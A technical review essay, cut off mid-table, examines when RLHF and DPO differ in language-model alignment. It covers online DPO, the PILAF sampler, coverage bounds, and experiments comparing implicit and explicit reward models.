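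In the earlier example, the true rewards are 2, 0 and 0, and the reward class has the form (t, 0, −t). If each comparison is equally likely to be A–B or B–C, the estimate of t centers on 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.216 for 100 comparisons. About 17% of the variance comes from the random mix of pairs and the rest from the labels. A perfect auxiliary model would remove the variance due to the mix of pairs, cutting the standard deviation to 0.197, but would not reduce the approximation error.

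Theorem 5.2 shows that this reduction in variance is zero to leading order if the main model is correctly specified, because no pair then pulls the best fit in either direction on average. It is also zero if the reference policy always gives the same response. Theorem 5.3 relates the reduction to the policy's average reward, where the benefit depends on how average reward curves around the best fit. Under a wrong model, the best fit may not be a maximum of average reward, so lower variance does not always increase reward.

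The reported gains are much larger than one would expect from the example. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's in about 80% of comparisons. VRPO used the hinge loss there, but that does not explain the result, because DPO with the hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO. On Reddit summaries, the improvement was modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a reference model that did not match the source of the responses.

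Lower variance probably does not explain all of the 80%. VRPO beat DPO even in a test on movie reviews, where a known reward generated the labels and the theory predicts no gain. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences poorly. VRPO also trains on new responses labeled by a second, more flexible preference model, and either the responses or the labels could help for reasons unrelated to variance. Training DPO on the same new responses and labels, without the correction terms, would help separate these explanations.

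## Does sampling from the current policy remove the difference?

Sampling from the current policy can narrow or reverse the difference between RLHF and DPO, but it does not reliably remove it. The effect depends largely on whether anyone labels the new responses. Two-stage RLHF scores them with its existing reward model, so they add no information about people's preferences. Online DPO collects new labels, and with these it can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes are equal but both misspecified. When the policy class is too small but the reward class is not, online DPO can still do worse than RLHF.

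### Two meanings of "online"

Swamy and colleagues call two-stage RLHF "online" because the policy generates responses during training and the reward model scores them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RLHF online only if the developer can collect more preference data during training. By that definition, standard two-stage RLHF is offline.

The two definitions mix up where the responses come from and who judges them:

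| Procedure | Source of responses | Judge | New information about preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed dataset | People, once | No |
| Second stage of RLHF | Current policy | Reward model fitted to the original comparisons | No |
| Online DPO with that reward model as labeler | Current policy | The same reward model | No |
| Online DPO with human labelers | Current policy | People | Yes |
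| RLHF with a retrained reward model | Current policy | People, then the retrained model | Yes |

Sampling from the current policy can add little when nobody judges the samples. SPIN is a fine-tuning method that treats a human demonstration as the winner of a comparison and the policy's own response as the loser. Swamy and colleagues prove that, for a version of SPIN with a linear loss, the policy's responses cancel out on average, so the expected update is exactly the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

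RLHF can also use new labels collected during training. An early RLHF paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), kept collecting human labels on samples from the current policy and retrained the reward model 19 times during reinforcement learning. This was important for summarization but not for simpler tasks about writing style.

### The PILAF sampler

If new labels are available, the developer still has to choose which pairs to label. Drawing both responses from the current policy seems natural, because regularized value depends on reward errors on the policy's own responses. But online DPO does not weight those errors correctly. The gradient of regularized value multiplies each pair's contribution by

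true gap − fitted gap,

while DPO's gradient uses the difference in preference probabilities,

σ(true gap) − σ(fitted gap).

For small errors, the second expression is roughly the first multiplied by σ′(fitted gap), the slope of σ at the fitted gap. This slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, so DPO gives too little weight to pairs that the policy already separates widely.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, correct this by drawing such pairs more often. Write r̂ for the implicit reward. Their sampler draws y and y′ with probability proportional to

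π(y) · π(y′)/σ′(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)),

which cancels the unwanted slope. Since 1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z), a mixture of two procedures produces these pairs. Sometimes both responses come from the current policy. Otherwise one comes from a policy proportional to π^(1+β) · π_ref^(−β), which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a policy proportional to π^(1−β) · π_ref^β, which partly undoes it.

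Suppose beta is 1, the reference policy is uniform over two responses and the current policy is (0.731, 0.269). PILAF draws both responses from the current policy about 45% of the time. Otherwise, it draws one from (0.881, 0.119) and the other from the reference policy. For language models, Feng and colleagues fix the mixing probability at one half and adjust the policy token by token, so generating each pair takes about 1.5 times as much compute.

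The experiments tested this version on Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward model in place of human labelers and beta set to 0.1. In online DPO, PILAF reached a regularized value of −6.42, compared with −7.11 for plain sampling from the current policy. The average rewards were almost the same (−4.88 and −4.96), so most of the gain came from staying closer to the reference policy. The baselines did not include two-stage RLHF.

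### How closely online DPO follows the true objective

Shi and colleagues make the connection to regularized value precise in their Theorem 2. For a given prompt, the online DPO loss with PILAF sampling has the same gradient as

(2β/Z) · [−V(π) + (1/(4β)) · average of ε · (true gap − fitted gap)²].

This loss averages over pairs from the current policy, and its gradient is taken with those pairs and the positive number Z held fixed. Without the last term, minimizing the loss would maximize regularized value, and Z would affect only the step size. But Z differs between prompts, so some prompts count for more than they should. Feng and colleagues remove this distortion in their theoretical version by reweighting the prompts.

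The number ε differs between pairs. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and no fitted gap is off by more than δ, then

|ε| ≤ δ/(6√3 · σ′(R + δ)).

This bound grows very quickly. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so δ can be as large as R. When δ = R, the bound is 0.24 for R = 0.5, 0.92 for R = 1 and about 1,150 for R = 4.

The actual deviation is smaller but has a clear pattern. When the fitted gap is zero, online DPO treats a true gap of g as if it were

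4 · (σ(g) − 0.5).

A gap of 1 counts as 0.92, a gap of 4 as 1.93 and a gap of 12 as 2.00. No gap can count as more than 2, because once people are nearly unanimous, their labels barely show how much better the winner is.

Theorem 2 holds whether or not the policy class contains the optimal policy. If the class contains it, δ can shrink to zero during training, which removes the deviation. If the class is too small to contain it, some gaps must stay wrong, so the deviation can persist however long training lasts.

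### A small policy class can still hold DPO back

Proposition 4 shows that online DPO can do worse than RLHF even with PILAF sampling. The example again uses policies with probabilities proportional to (e^t, e^(−t), 1), but limits t to the range −2 to 2. The true rewards of A, B and C are 12, 12 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and beta is 1. RLHF with the true reward gives t = 2 or t = −2, for a regularized value of 9.93. DPO stays at the reference policy, which has a value of 8, and online DPO converges to that policy too.

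Shi and colleagues support this numerically, by computing the gradients over the whole range of t. A short calculation agrees with them. With rewards this large, the push on t under PILAF is almost exactly proportional to

sinh(t) − sinh(2t), where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2,

and this always points back towards zero.

This happens because online DPO undercounts the large reward gaps. Once t is slightly positive, the policy produces A more often than B, so comparisons of A with C outnumber those of B with C, which pushes t further up. Comparisons of A with B push t back down, because people like A and B equally. The upward push is stronger in the gradient of regularized value, which counts the gap of 12 in full, but weaker in online DPO, which counts that gap as only 2.

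The result therefore depends on the size of the rewards relative to beta. Near t = 0, online DPO moves away from the reference policy only if beta is below a third of the gap as DPO measures it, which is 0.67 here, even though moving away would raise regularized value for any beta below 4.

With a weaker penalty, fresh comparisons can close the gap completely. In the example for Proposition 3, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and beta at 0.1, ordinary DPO stayed at the reference policy. Online DPO would also stay there if its comparisons were perfectly balanced, but any small departure from t = 0, even one caused by random variation in the samples, grows until t is close to 10 or −10, which is the RLHF solution. Proposition 4 therefore proves that fresh comparisons can fail to help, but not that they usually do.

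### Equal but wrong classes

When the reward class equals DPO's implicit reward class, RLHF and DPO tie. Shi and colleagues show in Proposition 7 that online DPO can beat both. They keep the policy class, reference policy and beta from Proposition 4 but change the rewards to 24, 12 and 0. This example is also numerical, and here online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, without PILAF. Working out the policies gives:

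| Method | t | Probabilities of A, B, C | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 12.0 |
| DPO and RLHF | 0.76 | 0.59, 0.13, 0.28 | 15.6 |
| Online DPO | 2 | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 | 20.3 |

Online DPO finds the best policy in the class. No value of t fits all the preferences, because a positive t ranks B below C and a negative t ranks A below C. With pairs from the uniform reference policy, comparisons of B with C are a third of all comparisons between different responses, and they keep the fitted t low. As online DPO learns to favor A, its policy rarely produces both B and C, and at t = 2 these comparisons are only 1.6% of the total.

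Sampling from the current policy therefore changes where DPO's projection fits well, but it does not enlarge the class. At t = 2 the policy still gives B a lower probability than C, although B's reward is higher by 12. This mistake now lowers expected reward by less because the policy seldom gives either answer.

RLHF has no new labels in this example. If the developer collected labeled comparisons from each new policy and refitted the reward model to them, RLHF would choose t = 0.76 in the first round, 1.69 in the second and 2 in the third. DPO retrained on the same batches would choose the same values, because the equivalence theorem applies in every round. Proposition 7 is evidence for collecting new labels, but it gives no reason to prefer DPO to an RLHF procedure that also collects them.

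### What comparisons from the reference policy can reveal

New labels can also help when the classes contain their targets, because the earlier lower bound from *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* applies to comparisons of responses from the reference policy. For n such comparisons, the bound is of order C/n, where C measures how poorly that policy covers the optimal policy's responses.

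The proof uses a reference policy that nearly always gives the same response, while several rare responses share the remaining probability. The possible optimal policies are all close to uniform and differ only in how they rank the rare responses. If the common response has a probability of 99.9% and ten rare ones share the other 0.1%, only about 20 of 10,000 comparisons would include a rare response. The rest would compare the common response with itself.

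This bound also applies to two-stage RLHF if all its labels come from such comparisons. The proof shows that the dataset contains limited information about the optimal policy, so the bound covers anything computed from the dataset, including a reward model and its scores for new responses. Using a different policy class does not avoid the bound, because the class in the proof already includes every policy that gives each response a positive probability.

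RLHF can avoid the bound if its reward model learned from other comparisons, or if a small but correct reward class excludes the difficult cases in the proof. The bound also sets only a minimum for the worst case, so RLHF and DPO can still differ on a particular problem.

### How much new labels help

The same paper proves that online DPO can avoid most of the harm from poor coverage. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs, people label them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. Even a rough first estimate makes the rare responses more common. If they rise from 0.1% to half of all responses in the example, 75% of the pairs in the next batch will include at least one.

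Let R be the limit on the length of the policy's parameter vector, and let beta be about 1/R. Leaving out constants, some logarithms and the dependence on the number of features, Corollary 3.3 compares the number of labels needed to estimate the parameters to within an error of e:

offline DPO: at least C/e²
online DPO: the larger of R²/e² and C · log(R/e).

With C = 10,000 and R = 10, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 1 million comparisons offline and about 46,000 online. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100 million offline and 1 million online.

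The exponential separation the paper describes applies only to the extra error caused by poor coverage. The error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Beyond that point, halving the error takes four times as many labels with either method, and online DPO's advantage levels off at a factor of about C/R², or 100 in this example.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the optimal policy, so it does not cover the misspecified examples above. Its policy class is the shared-feature model in which RLHF and DPO coincide, so RLHF with a matching reward model, refitted to each new batch, would get the same guarantee.

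### Does RLHF win by being on-policy?

RLHF trains the policy on its own responses, but this cannot fully explain why RLHF beats DPO on the same comparisons. By the equivalence theorem, the two methods would perform equally well if that were their only difference.

Sampling from the current policy cannot correct the reward model's mistakes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyzes reward distillation, which trains a policy so that its implicit reward gaps match those of a fixed reward model. In Theorem 5.1, repeated sampling from the current policy lowers the error bound quickly, but never below the reward model's own error.

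Comparisons of online with offline DPO have a related problem, because the online method usually gets more labels as well as different responses. In the paper's summarization experiment, online DPO trained for five rounds on new pairs labeled by a fixed reward model, while offline DPO made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Online DPO did much better, and offline DPO stopped improving early, but online DPO had about five times as many labeled pairs. Giving offline DPO five batches of labeled pairs from the starting policy would show how much of the gain came from sampling the current policy.

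## Do the predictions hold in experiments built to test them?

The experimental results mostly go in the direction the theorems predict, but none shows that misspecification is the cause. Shi and colleagues weakened the policy or the reward model of a small language model, and RLHF and online DPO then ranked in the predicted order. But RLHF also did better than online DPO when they weakened neither, where the theory predicts an eventual tie. In separate tests, explicit reward models often rank new responses more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards do, and researchers disagree about why.

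### Weak policies and weak reward models

Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two answers is safer and which is better. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 question-and-answer examples to get the reference policy. They used a separate model's harmlessness scores as the true reward, so they could check each policy against a known target. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

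They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, the stacked layers that make up the network. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and a linear scoring head. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks of about 20 million weights each, so the weak policy still had roughly 350 million trainable weights and the weak reward model about 20 million. In the runs with a strong reward, RLHF used the harmlessness model itself instead of learning a reward.

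| Policy | RLHF's reward | Prediction with unlimited training | Result after three iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | True reward | Tie | RLHF ahead |
| Half frozen | True reward | RLHF at least as good | RLHF ahead |
| Fully trained | Weak reward model | DPO at least as good | Online DPO ahead |
| Half frozen | Weak reward model | Either can win | Online DPO ahead |

Shi and colleagues plot the gaps as curves but don't report their values. The axes span about 0.7 points of score for the weak policy, 1.0 for the weak reward model and 0.7 when both are weak, so each gap can be at most roughly that large. Shi and colleagues attribute the result when both are weak to the reward model being too weak.

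In the first row, they also multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 or 4, and RLHF's lead grew with the multiplier. This fits the earlier result that online DPO undercounts large reward gaps. If two responses differ by 1 on the harmlessness score, online DPO at the start of training responds to 99% of the scaled gap at a multiplier of 0.4, 92% at 1 and 48% at 4. The undercounting slows online DPO but does not change where training ends if the policy class contains the optimal policy. RLHF therefore probably leads in the first row because it trains faster.

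The second row is harder to interpret because RLHF beats online DPO even with a fully trained policy, so a lead with a half-frozen policy is not by itself evidence of misspecification. Stronger evidence would be a lead that grows when the blocks are frozen, at the same reward scale, and persists however long training continues. Three iterations are too few to show that it persists. Freezing blocks also changes how quickly a network learns, which could widen a gap in speed without any misspecification. Nobody checked whether 350 million trainable weights were too few to represent the optimal policy.

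### Two loss functions on the same responses

The RLHF in these runs was also unusual. Shi and colleagues replaced PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, with a more stable method that draws two responses from the current policy and minimizes

[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) − (r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))]²,

where r is the reward given to RLHF and r̂ is the policy's implicit reward. Online DPO also drew both responses from the current policy. Instead of a single noisy label for each pair, it received the exact preference probability, σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), computed from the true reward.

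When RLHF has the true reward, the two methods therefore get the same information, since a probability of 0.88 implies a reward gap of 2. They differ in their loss, which is squared error in reward gaps for RLHF and the logistic loss for online DPO. The first two rows test this difference. Those rows include no first stage of RLHF, no finite set of labels and no fixed pair distribution, which is what the theorems about ordinary DPO concern.

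The weak-reward runs do include a learned reward model, but several things change at once. RLHF's reward model learned from a fixed dataset, while online DPO received exact probabilities on fresh responses. RLHF could have done worse because 20 million weights were too few, because the dataset was too small or because the policy moved away from the responses in it. Training every layer of the reward model on the same dataset would show how much of the gap comes from freezing layers. Without that run, the result only confirms what most people already believed, that a poor reward model hurts RLHF.

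### Reward accuracy with few comparisons

Shi and colleagues' last experiment uses ordinary offline DPO. They trained DPO and an explicit reward model on the same 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, starting from the same fine-tuned GPT-2. They did this once with safety labels and once with overall-quality labels, then measured how often each reward ranked held-out pairs correctly.

The explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as comparisons became scarcer, on both safety and quality labels. The plotted accuracies were roughly 54% to 64% for safety and 50% to 75% for quality, although every model reached at least 85% on its training data. Both kinds of reward were therefore overfitting, and this hurt DPO's implicit reward more.

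This result agrees with the claim that an explicit reward needs fewer comparisons, but it only weakly supports the proof based on sparse rewards. In that proof, the whole advantage comes from the reward model's L1 penalty. In the experiment, Shi and colleagues trained both models under the same settings, so something else must have helped the explicit reward model.

### The same network with two kinds of reward

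Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit rewards with DPO's implicit reward in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and looked for the cause of the implicit reward's poorer generalization. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of six instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both kinds of reward model used the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry loss, and training updated all the weights. Both ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly.

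One set of models learned from 2,000 general chat comparisons in UltraFeedback, and another from 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions in RewardMATH. Each test set had 200 pairs. For some tests, GPT-4.1 reworded the UltraFeedback responses or translated them into French or Spanish, which changes the words and leaves the meaning alone. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six models and three seeds:

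| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
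| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code, averaged | 50.5 | 51.7 |

On ordinary UltraFeedback test pairs, the explicit reward model did better than the implicit one in all 18 combinations of model and seed. But after training on chat, the implicit models did much better on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and somewhat better on code. Implicit rewards therefore do not always generalize worse.

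Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in the individual tokens. The strongest support in the table is that the implicit models' accuracy falls from 97.2% to 51.5% between two sets of mathematical solutions, while the explicit models' accuracy does not fall. The UltraFeedback results support the conclusion less well. When the wording or language changes, the explicit models keep about 65% of their advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, and the implicit models keep about 70%. Translation into French replaces most of the tokens in a response, yet it lowers the implicit models' accuracy by only 3 points and the explicit models' by nearly 11. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test responses already differ in wording from the training responses, so most of the implicit models' loss occurs before the rewording. That may be right,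 but if so, the rewording test adds little evidence of its own.

### Why the choice of words matters

The theory starts by asking how one training step on a comparison changes the reward of some other response. To make the answer tractable, Razin and colleagues hold fixed the network's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that encode the text read so far. An explicit reward is a single weight vector u applied to the representation h(x, y) of the finished response. After one small step on a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the reward of any other response changes by

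η · g · h(x̄, ȳ) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)),

where x̄ and ȳ are the other prompt and response, η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The words matter only through the representation. A response that resembles the winner more than the loser gains reward even if it shares no words with either.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Tokens that match those of the winner in similar contexts raise the reward. Different tokens can lower it, especially when each would have been likely in the other's place. For example, making "yes" more likely after "the answer is" can make "sure" less likely, even though they mean the same thing, because both draw on the same total probability.

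Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives an extreme case in which every response is a single token. The log-ratio of two responses is then

log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) = (u_w − u_l) · h(x),

where u_w and u_l are the weight vectors that the output layer keeps for those two tokens. The normalizing sum cancels, so a training step changes only these two vectors. Suppose the training data compare "yes" with "no", and the test compares "sure" with "never". The vectors for "sure" and "never" never change, so their implicit rewards stay equal, and the model scores 50% by the convention that a tie counts as half. An explicit model has one vector for all responses. If the representation of "sure" resembles that of "yes", and "never" resembles "no", it ranks the new pair correctly.

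The theorem involves no misspecification, since both models can fit the training data perfectly. The implicit reward fails because the comparisons contain no information about some of its parameters, as in the earlier example where nobody compared C with anything. In Llama-3.2-1B, the explicit model's scoring vector has 2,048 weights, while an output layer with a separate vector for each of the vocabulary's 128,256 tokens has about 263 million. Comparisons that include "sure" and "never" would fix the problem. A full preference dataset covers most common words, so the implicit reward's disadvantage might be smaller with a full dataset than in runs with 2,000 comparisons.

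A controlled experiment produced a larger failure. Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer responses that agree with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original phrases perfectly, even on new prompts. When the phrases were reworded, the explicit models still had 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones had about 2%.

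A score of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that led them to the wrong answer. The word "My" may be the cause. Half of the rejected training phrases began with it, and so did both reworded phrases that express agreement (one was "My response would be certainly"). Training that makes "My" less likely as an opening word lowers the implicit reward of those phrases. This is the kind of token cue the theory describes, but the test used only two reworded phrases on each side, so the 2% may reflect these particular phrases more than rewording in general.

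### Which explanations have Razin and colleagues tested?

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to generate them. Some researchers, including Swamy and colleagues, had suggested that DPO suffers when good answers are harder to produce than to recognize, and the proof counters that argument as applied to reward accuracy. A policy that multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then renormalizes, gives every correct response an implicit reward δ higher than every incorrect one, so it ranks them perfectly. But its chance of producing a correct response is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference policy's. If δ equals β and the reference policy succeeds once in a billion attempts, the new policy succeeds fewer than three times in a billion.

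The guarantee is weaker for large margins. At the beta of 0.01 that Razin and colleagues used in their experiments, a margin of 1 allows a factor of e^100, which is too large to rule anything out. But ranking accuracy doesn't require a large margin, so the proof is still enough to counter the argument about accuracy.

They confirmed it with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect routes on ten-point graphs. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%, yet the implicit model's policy produced no correct routes. The task may favor the implicit reward, because the model can check each step of a route against the list of connections as it reads.

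Razin and colleagues' evidence on this point concerns only how accurately the two kinds of reward rank given responses. They accept that the difficulty of generation may still explain why policies trained with RLHF and DPO perform differently, which is the question Swamy and colleagues asked.

They also tested whether two structural differences explain the gap. An implicit reward sums a term for every token, whereas an explicit reward uses only the representation of the finished response. The gap remained when they trained explicit reward models on the representations of all the tokens, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward.

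Razin and colleagues did not test Shi and colleagues' explanation, that a policy has a harder target to fit because each token's probability must account for what could follow. Removing the reference policy comes closest, but even with a uniform reference policy, the first token's optimal probability depends on the rewards of everything that could come after it. Razin and colleagues object that the dual-token proof uses an unusual form of reward model and an estimation method tailored to one true reward. The second objection is right, since DPO with an equivalent penalty would do just as well. But objections to the proof don't settle whether the harder target matters in practice.

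### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two explanations of why an implicit reward might need more comparisons are compatible, and each applies in a setting where the other cannot. In Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues, responses are one token long, so the policy has no later tokens to anticipate and the target is no harder for it. In the dual-token task, both methods use the same known features and encounter no unfamiliar words, so token cues cannot be the problem.

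The explanations conflict only if one is meant to give the main cause in real language models. Shi and colleagues infer that explicit rewards are usually better because real rewards are simple. That doesn't explain why the implicit models win by 22 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs after training on chat. The token account doesn't explain this result either, although it doesn't predict an advantage for explicit models when the subject changes. Razin and colleagues leave the question open.

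An experiment could separate the two by varying the causes independently. Take the earlier example in which the first token is A, B, C or D, the second is X or Y, and the reward is 1 for X. When the chance of X depends on the first token, the policy has to learn a different soft value for each one. If the reference policy instead gives X a probability of 0.5 after every first token, all four soft values are 0.62 at beta 1, and the optimal policy leaves the first token alone. The test could then use either the trained tokens or new ones with the same meanings and similar representations:

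| Soft values | Familiar tokens | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Neither account predicts a gap | Token cues predict a gap |
| Different | Harder target predicts a gap | Both predict a gap |

Repeating this with increasing numbers of comparisons would show how quickly each gap closes. A version for real language models would add several rewordings of each training response to UltraFeedback, with exact repeats as a control. If token cues are the main cause, the rewordings should narrow the gap. If the main cause is the harder target, the rewordings should make little difference, because they contain no new information about what people prefer. Either version would also require optimizing a policy against the explicit reward and comparing it with DPO's, which Razin and colleagues did not do. They mainly measured ranking accuracy, but they also found that explicit rewards separate responses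 by wider margins. On ordinary UltraFeedback test pairs, the margin averaged 1.01 standard deviations of the reward for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Wider margins can make reinforcement learning easier, but neither ranking accuracy nor margin width shows which method would give the better policy.

### Newer tests

No direct replication of either set of experiments seems to have appeared in 2026. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, is consistent with the UltraFeedback result. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while three explicit reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. At picking the best of several responses, Tulu 3 scored 31.1% and the explicit models scored between 38.2% and 49.2%. But these are released models from different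 developers, trained on different data, so the data could explain the gap as easily as the kind of reward.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) holds more constant but compares only variants of DPO. It trains models with each variant on UltraFeedback, then tests their implicit rewards on that dataset and two unfamiliar ones. Two variants, DPOP and DPO with an added fine-tuning loss, lost more accuracy than the other methods. Implicit rewards can therefore differ in accuracy even with the same training data, so a single DPO run may not represent them all.

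Results could also differ for larger models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares training methods under identical conditions at several model sizes and finds that their ranking changes between 3 and 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, an online reinforcement learning method called SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points. The study did not vary the reward or policy class, so it cannot test the theorems, but it suggests that results from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 may not hold for much larger models.

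## Which published gaps between RLHF and DPO can the theorems explain?

The theorems match the direction of most published gaps between RLHF and DPO, but none of the experiments that theorists cite isolates misspecification as the cause. Shi and colleagues list several of these experiments as support for their propositions. In nearly all of them, the two methods also differed in another way that could explain the result, such as how well the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning or how many labeled responses each method received.

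### DPO ahead in 2023

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model," which introduced DPO, compared it with PPO-based RLHF. In the paper's most controlled test, GPT-2 Large was trained to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, which made it possible to plot each policy's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same divergence.

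Shi and colleagues read this as an example of Proposition 5, in which RLHF loses because its reward class is too small. They note that the reward model started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs. But DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as its reward, which a weak reward model cannot explain. With the true reward and exact optimization, RLHF returns the policy in its class with the highest regularized value, so no DPO policy from the same class could have both more reward and less divergence. So PPO must have fallen short of the optimum. Proposition 5 also assumes noisy Bradley–Terry labels, whereas here the response with the higher classifier score was always preferred.

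DPO's lead was smaller on a second task, summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt specified concise summaries and 47% when it did not, so the wording of the prompt changed which method GPT-4 preferred.

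### PPO ahead in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reported the opposite result. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. In a different experiment from the paper, on the SafeRLHF dataset, the models that scored helpfulness and harm took no part in training, so PPO did not have the true reward. Shi and colleagues nevertheless cite this experiment as a case where RLHF had a perfect reward signal and so won, as Proposition 3 predicts.

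The choice of pairs also affected DPO's result. If both responses in a pair were safe, the label favored the more helpful one. Otherwise it favored the safer one. These are the scores for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harm (lower is better) | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, main comparison | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| DPO, keeping pairs with two safe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
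| Iterative DPO | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |

For the main DPO run, the researchers removed every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, so DPO could not learn from the remaining pairs which of two safe answers was more helpful. When the researchers kept the pairs with two safe responses, DPO scored higher than PPO on helpfulness, but its answers were less safe. PPO still had the better combination of helpfulness and safety, but DPO's low helpfulness in the main comparison came at least partly from the data rather than from its policy class.

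Xu and colleagues used a perfect signal for programming, which was whether a program passed its tests. They trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. On introductory problems, the starting model solved 38.6%, iterative DPO 34.2% and PPO 44.4%. On the harder CodeContests benchmark, the starting model solved 15.2%, ordinary DPO solved no problems and PPO solved 22.4%.

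These results do not test Proposition 3 either. PPO ran the tests on new programs throughout training, so it kept receiving new labels. Ordinary DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs, and iterative DPO used batches of five sampled programs per problem. PPO's lead over iterative DPO on introductory problems also grew from 3.4 points at 13 billion parameters to 10.2 points at 34 billion. If the policy class had been too small, the larger model should have narrowed the gap.

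Tuning mattered even more. With small batches and none of the improvements Xu and colleagues recommend, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, well below iterative DPO. Normalizing the learning signal, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference policy raised this to 44.4%. The last change also alters the objective, which no longer penalizes departures from the original model. But on the dialogue task, even untuned PPO clearly beat DPO (0.706 versus 0.611 on an outside reward model), so tuning cannot explain every gap in the paper.

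Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy PPO can return minimizes the DPO loss, but that this loss has other minimizers that PPO cannot return. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites this result to reject the equivalence of the two methods. The proof uses a response C that the reference policy never produces and that appears in no preference comparison. A policy that minimizes the DPO loss can give C a probability of 0.9, while any policy PPO returns must give it zero.

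The difference depends on that zero probability, but a language model gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest evenly between A and B. At beta 0.1, if the reward model scores C 0.84 above A, RLHF makes C nine times as likely as A, the same ratio as in the DPO solution. The comparisons do not rule out that score, so with matching classes both methods can make the same mistake.

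### A closer comparison on a general assistant

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled the data more tightly. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with each method on the same five preference datasets. On every dataset, PPO had a higher average score over 11 benchmarks than DPO, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The mean difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant.

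They then tried larger reward models and a different starting model, using UltraFeedback as the preference data:

| Training | Tülu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 61.0 | 64.1 |
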